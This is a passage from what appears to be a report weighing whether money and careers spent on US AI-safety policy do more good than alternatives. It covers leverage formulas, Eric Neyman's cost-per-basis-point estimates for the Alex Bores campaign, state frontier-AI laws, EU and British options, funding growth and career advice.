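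To count these harms, it helps to divide H into two parts. Let D be the damage a policy would do if adopted, such as displacing a better state law. Let C be the damage from the campaign itself, such as a partisan backlash, which can happen even if the bill fails. Then

leverage = A × (R × T − D) − C.

In the original invented example, R × T was 50 basis points and A was 2%. If D is 5 and C is 0.1, leverage is 0.8, as before. If D is 60, leverage falls to −0.3. Better advocacy then makes things worse, since doubling A to 4% would lower leverage to −0.5.

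Suppose an advocate thinks D is equally likely to be 5 or 60. The average is 32.5, which gives a leverage of 0.25, so the work is still worth something despite the possibility of harm. But if the advocate could learn the true value of D first and campaign only when it was 5, the expected leverage would rise to 0.4, before subtracting the cost of finding out. That is a reason to pay for careful drafting and outside criticism before campaigning.

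80,000 Hours advises people to ideally eliminate any course of action that might have a big negative effect. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any emergency power, but a government that can't stop a dangerous model also runs a large risk. The advice works better as a reason to prefer policies that officials can correct.

| Policy | Main way it could backfire | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
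| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Displacing stricter state duties | A federal floor |
| Testing capacity at CAISI | False reassurance, or help for offensive hacking | Published limits and failures, and separation from military work |
| Compulsory audits | False reassurance and capture by the companies that pay | Common standards and penalties for bad audits |
| Power to halt a model | Punishment of disfavoured companies | Published reasons and prompt court review |
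| A single national standard that overrides state law | Locking in weak rules | An early expiry date |

Information and testing policies look least likely to backfire. They leave officials free to change their minds, and they don't require Congress to decide now which models are safe. But they may prevent less harm, since somebody still has to act on what they reveal. If a reporting law has an R × T of only 10, a D of 1, an A of 2% and a C of 0.1, its leverage is 0.08, well below the 0.25 for the riskier policy. But if stronger opposition cut A for the riskier policy to 0.5%, that policy's leverage would fall to about −0.01, and the reporting law would be the better choice.

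## Would money and careers do more good elsewhere?

A reporting law with a leverage of 0.08 is worth campaigning for only if the same money would not achieve more elsewhere. Ranking US policy highly also requires estimates for the alternatives, which hardly anyone has published. The most explicit public estimate is for a single congressional campaign.

### The Bores estimate

In October 2025, Eric Neyman, a theoretical computer scientist, urged people worried about AI to donate to Alex Bores's campaign for Congress in Manhattan. Bores was the main author of New York's RAISE Act. Neyman first estimated how much a donation would raise Bores's chance of winning, then how much a win would lower the risk from AI.

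The district is so Democratic that the party's primary decides the seat. Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%. He guessed that the campaign could gain one vote for every extra $300 it spent on advertising, so $300,000 would bring in 1,000 votes and change the result 1.6% of the time:

$300,000 ÷ 1.6 ≈ $190,000 per percentage point.

Neyman thought money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much, because a candidate who raises a lot early attracts endorsements. He then increased the estimated cost by about a tenth, since a strong start might provoke more spending by Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC. These adjustments brought his estimate to about $85,000 per percentage point.

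For the value of a win he multiplied four judgements:

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or two basis points.

The 5% is the difference in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) between a US government that generally decides wisely on AI and one that doesn't. Congress makes about 10% of the government's AI decisions, weighted by importance. Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. The final doubling accounts for other jobs he might later hold, such as a cabinet post.

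A commenter on the post summarised the result as $4 million to $5 million per basis point. With the launch-day figure, the sum is

$85,000 ÷ (0.01 × 2) = $4.25 million.

The commenter had seen a suggested threshold of $100 million per basis point for a good bet, so the campaign looked like extremely good value.

In his April 2026 *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman estimated that a $3,500 donation raised Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. At that rate, a percentage point cost about $350,000 and a basis point roughly $17 million. He initially called the new effect slightly larger than the old one, but a reader pointed out that it was only about a quarter as large. Neyman explained that the benefit of early money had gone, as he had expected. The race had stayed close, which made each vote about 1.5 times as likely to matter, but far more money had come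 in than he expected, which cut the effect of each dollar by a factor of about 2.5.

Neyman wrote that a win had become more valuable, partly because other legislators would fear Leading the Future less, but he did not revise the figure of two basis points. The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs.

| Version | Cost of one percentage point | Value of a win | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
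| Launch day, October 2025 | $85,000 | 2 basis points | $4.25 million |
| Rest of 2025 | $105,000 | 2 | $5.25 million |
| April 2026 | About $350,000 | 2 | About $17 million |
| April 2026, if a win were worth twice as much | About $350,000 | 4 | About $9 million |
| Launch day, if Bores improved Congress by 0.2% | $85,000 | 0.2 | $42.5 million |

Michael Dickens, another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, rebuilt the first half of the model using ranges instead of single numbers. He found its structure very reasonable, but his middle 50% range for the cost of a percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000, compared with Neyman's launch-day range of $40,000 to $170,000. The cost of a vote affected the result most, and the top of Dickens's range for it was ten times the bottom. He described the next two most important inputs, the bonus for early money and the discount for provoking opponents,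 as completely made up, and thought the discount was probably too small.

Dickens did not check the second half, which is much weaker. Bores would have been one of 535 members of Congress, or about 0.2%, so an improvement of 2% implies about ten times the average member's influence on AI. A specialist in a subject that few colleagues understand might have that much influence, but a first-term member might not. The calculation should also compare Bores with whoever would otherwise hold the seat, and it should account for possible harm. One commenter worried that Bores was too keen on AI innovation and might oppose a ban that an ordinary Democrat would accept.

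### What the primary result shows

Bores lost to Micah Lasher on June 23, 2026. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports 39% for Lasher and 35% for Bores. The margin was 4,303 votes out of about 108,000. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. AI groups spent heavily on both sides, and the campaign also focused on Israel, so the loss has several plausible causes besides the industry's money.

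The result says very little about Neyman's estimate. By April he gave Bores a 30% chance, so he thought a loss more likely than a win. Someone who gave Bores 10% also expected a loss. The result favours the pessimist over Neyman by a factor of only

0.90 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.3.

The effect of a donation is even harder to infer, because it is the difference between the candidate's chances of winning with and without the money. To detect a one-percentage-point difference reliably, an experimenter would need about 33,000 similar races with the extra money and 33,000 without it. In a model like Neyman's, almost every donation does not change who wins, and the value comes from the rare race that ends in a near tie.

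The spending gives slightly better evidence about the cost of a vote. In April, Neyman expected $3,500 to bring about five votes, or $700 each. If the $15 million that Public First spent for Bores had worked that well, it would account for about 21,000 of his 37,637 votes. This seems high, although super PACs can't coordinate with a campaign and probably spend less efficiently. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that in the first twelve competitive races called in November, crypto and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. This doesn't show that money had no effect, because the groups may have chosen difficult races, but it is a reason to prefer the higher estimates of a vote's cost.

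Bores's defeat left the 2% figure untested, but Neyman's second choice, Scott Wiener, won his race in California, and his first term in the House could help test it. If Wiener gets safety language that other members would have left out into a major bill, it will seem more plausible that one committed specialist can have ten times the usual influence.

### State law

State legislatures have a better record on frontier safety than Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to tell the state's emergency office about critical incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

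Bores's original bill would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage, but the governor signed a weaker version. Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law that the FRONTIER Act would partly displace.

The best argument for working in the states is that extra effort there is more likely to produce a law. State legislatures enacted about 12% of the AI bills introduced in 2025, while Congress has passed almost none. In New York, the leaders of the two chambers decide which bills get a vote. Bores used goodwill he had built up on other bills to persuade them to take up the RAISE Act despite heavy industry lobbying. A similar effort by one House member could not get a bill past the Senate filibuster and a hostile president.

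State laws reduce risk less, though, because no state can order a nationwide halt. Their effect also depends on how they define incidents. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face breach would probably not have qualified on that ground. Congress could override these laws, and that possibility lowers T.

A state law can be useful even if Congress later replaces it, because it gives developers a reason to want a federal standard. Someone with good contacts in Albany or Sacramento and none in Washington may have more influence on federal law by working on state policy.

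### AI companies

A company's own staff can fix a dangerous test before it runs. OpenAI could have isolated its agents better in July without a vote in Congress, a comment period or a court's approval. This speed is the best argument for working inside a company, especially for people who expect the most dangerous systems to arrive before 2029.

Even employees who are not senior have some power, because executives depend on a fairly small number of researchers who could easily find work at a competitor. For example, Greg Brockman withdrew his second donation to Leading the Future because OpenAI's staff objected.

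The same competition limits what an employee can achieve. A safety team can persuade its own company to delay a model, but it can't make other companies wait, and managers may overrule it when a rival is about to launch. Its work may also help the company sell more capable systems sooner. The value of such a job depends on whether it comes with authority over training, security or release. A government post with even modest powers is much better than a company job writing policy papers that no manager has to follow.

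### Technical research

Laws that require safe models depend on somebody knowing how to make models safe and how to check that they are. Better methods would improve every audit and emergency order discussed so far, and developers in China could use any published methods without a treaty.

The research has begun to have practical uses. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, as one of two main outside groups to analyse the Hugging Face breach. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says such organisations clearly would not exist without philanthropy. They also train people regulators could later hire, so funding research can strengthen policy too.

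Neyman argues that the best technical research already has rich funders. In December 2025, he guessed that a donation to Bores was about 25 times as good as one to a standard AI safety charity, or about ten times as good for a donor who cared only about preventing an AI takeover. At the cost he estimated for late 2025, the tenfold comparison implies that the charities need about $52 million to reduce risk by one basis point. If the charities' value stayed the same, the April estimate cuts the campaign's advantage from tenfold to about threefold, which is small enough that it could easily come from errors in the guesses.

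The difference between 25 and ten comes from a disagreement about values as well as facts. Neyman puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at only 20%. He places most of the value in that best outcome. An action's value is then roughly

0.20 × (increase in the chance of avoiding takeover) + 0.75 × (increase in the chance of an excellent future if there is no takeover).

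On these numbers, raising the second chance by one percentage point is worth nearly four times as much as raising the first by one point. He therefore gives great weight to putting honest, competent people in government, whereas someone who thinks takeover is 90% likely would give more weight to research that prevents it.

He also compared the campaign with training people for policy careers. His "admittedly wild guess" was that $500,000 to $1 million could create one additional career in AI governance, so the $8.5 million equivalent to a Bores victory would create about ten. He thought those ten careers were worth less than the victory, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten. By that reasoning, careers would cost between $4 million and $43 million per basis point. The lower part of that range is cheaper than his April estimate for the campaign.

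### Europe and Britain

The European Union has a binding law on the most capable general-purpose AI models, but Congress has not passed one. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them from August 2026. American companies have to comply if they offer such models in Europe. A new official can therefore work on enforcing a law in Brussels, but may spend years trying to get one passed in Washington.

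The EU has less power over dangers that begin inside an American company. A developer could delay its European launch and keep using the model internally, and American officials could send inspectors into a Californian data centre more easily than European officials could. Still, if a company improves its tests to satisfy EU regulators, it will probably use the improved tests everywhere.

Britain has no comparable statute, but it has built a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, and has authority over much of Google DeepMind's research. Berger told Smith that government institutes, including the American and British ones, have struggled to keep staff, so a skilled evaluator might make a large difference at either of those two. British and European citizens can usually get a job with their own governments much more easily than with the American one.

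### Public campaigns

A campaign that changes what voters demand could help state laws, federal laws and company policies at once. It could build on widespread concern. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll reported by NDTV Profit said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centre development.

But those local votes show that voters are mobilising around data centres, and restricting one in a single city does little about catastrophic risk. Since most people already want AI under human control, persuading a few more would hardly change Congress. A campaign would do more good if it made existing supporters care enough to judge a senator by one specific vote. This is harder and more likely to turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Small campaigns in the states of a few undecided Republican senators look more promising than national advertising.

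### How crowded is the field?

In 2023, 80,000 Hours could reasonably call government work on AI neglected. Funding has since grown enormously, as campaign spending on both sides of the 2026 elections showed. According to Smith, Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, about twice as much as last year.

Far more may come from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger says that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give about $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. These figures depend on the listings going as planned and on founders and employees keeping their pledges.

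If only 1% of that $40 billion went to US AI policy (an invented share), the field would receive $400 million a year. That is more than six times what Public First spent on the whole election. A common rule of thumb is that an extra dollar does a sixth as much good when a field has six times as much money. In this report's starting case, A would fall from 2% to about 0.33%. This would reduce the expected benefit from 1.00 basis point to 0.17, slightly less than the expected harm of 0.20.

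This happened quickly in the Bores campaign. Neyman's estimate of the cost of an extra vote rose from about $300 to $700 within six months, mainly because Bores and outside groups had much more money to spend.

Some kinds of money will stay scarce. Neyman notes that much Anthropic equity is pledged to 501(c)(3) charities. US tax law forbids these charities from supporting candidates and limits how much they can lobby. Research and policy analysis may therefore become crowded with new money long before lobbying does. The new wealth also can't replace individuals' donations to candidates, which the law limits to $3,500 per candidate in each election.

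There seems to be no public count of the people in Washington who work on catastrophic risk from AI, but the AI safety caucus and the many bills in Congress show that the field is no longer nearly empty. Parts of it are still short of money or skilled people. CAISI gets only a fraction of the money Watney thinks it needs, and few people can both evaluate a frontier model and write a rule that survives in court. As money grows faster than the supply of such people, careers become more valuable relative to donations. People who can start and run a good organisation may be the scarcest.

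### Who should choose US policy?

The case for choosing US policy work is strongest for American citizens with relevant skills. Most federal civil service jobs are open only to citizens, and many of the posts that matter for AI require a security clearance. Permanent residents can donate to candidates but are eligible for fewer government jobs. Other foreigners can't legally donate to candidates, though they can work at American think tanks, do technical research or join a company. Many of them would probably do more good in London or Brussels, where they can hold positions of authority.

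For donors, the answer depends on how much they can give and whether the money can go only to charities. A small donor can give directly to an unusually good candidate in a close primary, which a charity can't do, however rich it is. A large donor might do more by funding either lobbying on the text of a specific bill or an organisation that trains auditors. Donors whose money can go only to charities should weigh policy work and technical research on equal terms.

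A donation can also damage a career, because federal records make it public and an administration might refuse to hire people who gave to its opponents. Neyman worked out when this risk outweighs the benefit. Let p be the probability that a person will seek a federal job, and r the value of having that person in government as a fraction of the value of electing Bores. He put the chance that a donation would cost a technical researcher such a job at 10%, and valued a policy of giving $7,000 to the very best candidates at 0.2% of a Bores victory. Giving is then worthwhile if

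0.10 × p × r < 0.002,

which means that p × r must be below 2%. For policy specialists he doubled the chance of losing the job, so the limit is 1%. A technical researcher with a 10% chance of seeking a federal job and an r of 3% scores 0.3% and should donate. A policy specialist with a 50% chance and an r of 5% scores 2.5% and should keep the money. One commenter replied that nobody checks such records, but another pointed out that federal hiring is different from ordinary hiring.

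Forecasts of when decisive AI systems will arrive matter most to people choosing a career. Someone who expects them by 2028 should favour jobs that carry authority soon, such as testing models at CAISI, securing weights inside a company or enforcing the European law. A junior job in Congress makes sense on that forecast only if it involves a bill likely to advance in the next year or two. Someone who expects such systems in the 2040s has time to spend a decade becoming a senior civil servant. By then the field may have plenty of funding, but an official who understands the technology and knows how to write a rule would probably still be hard to replace.
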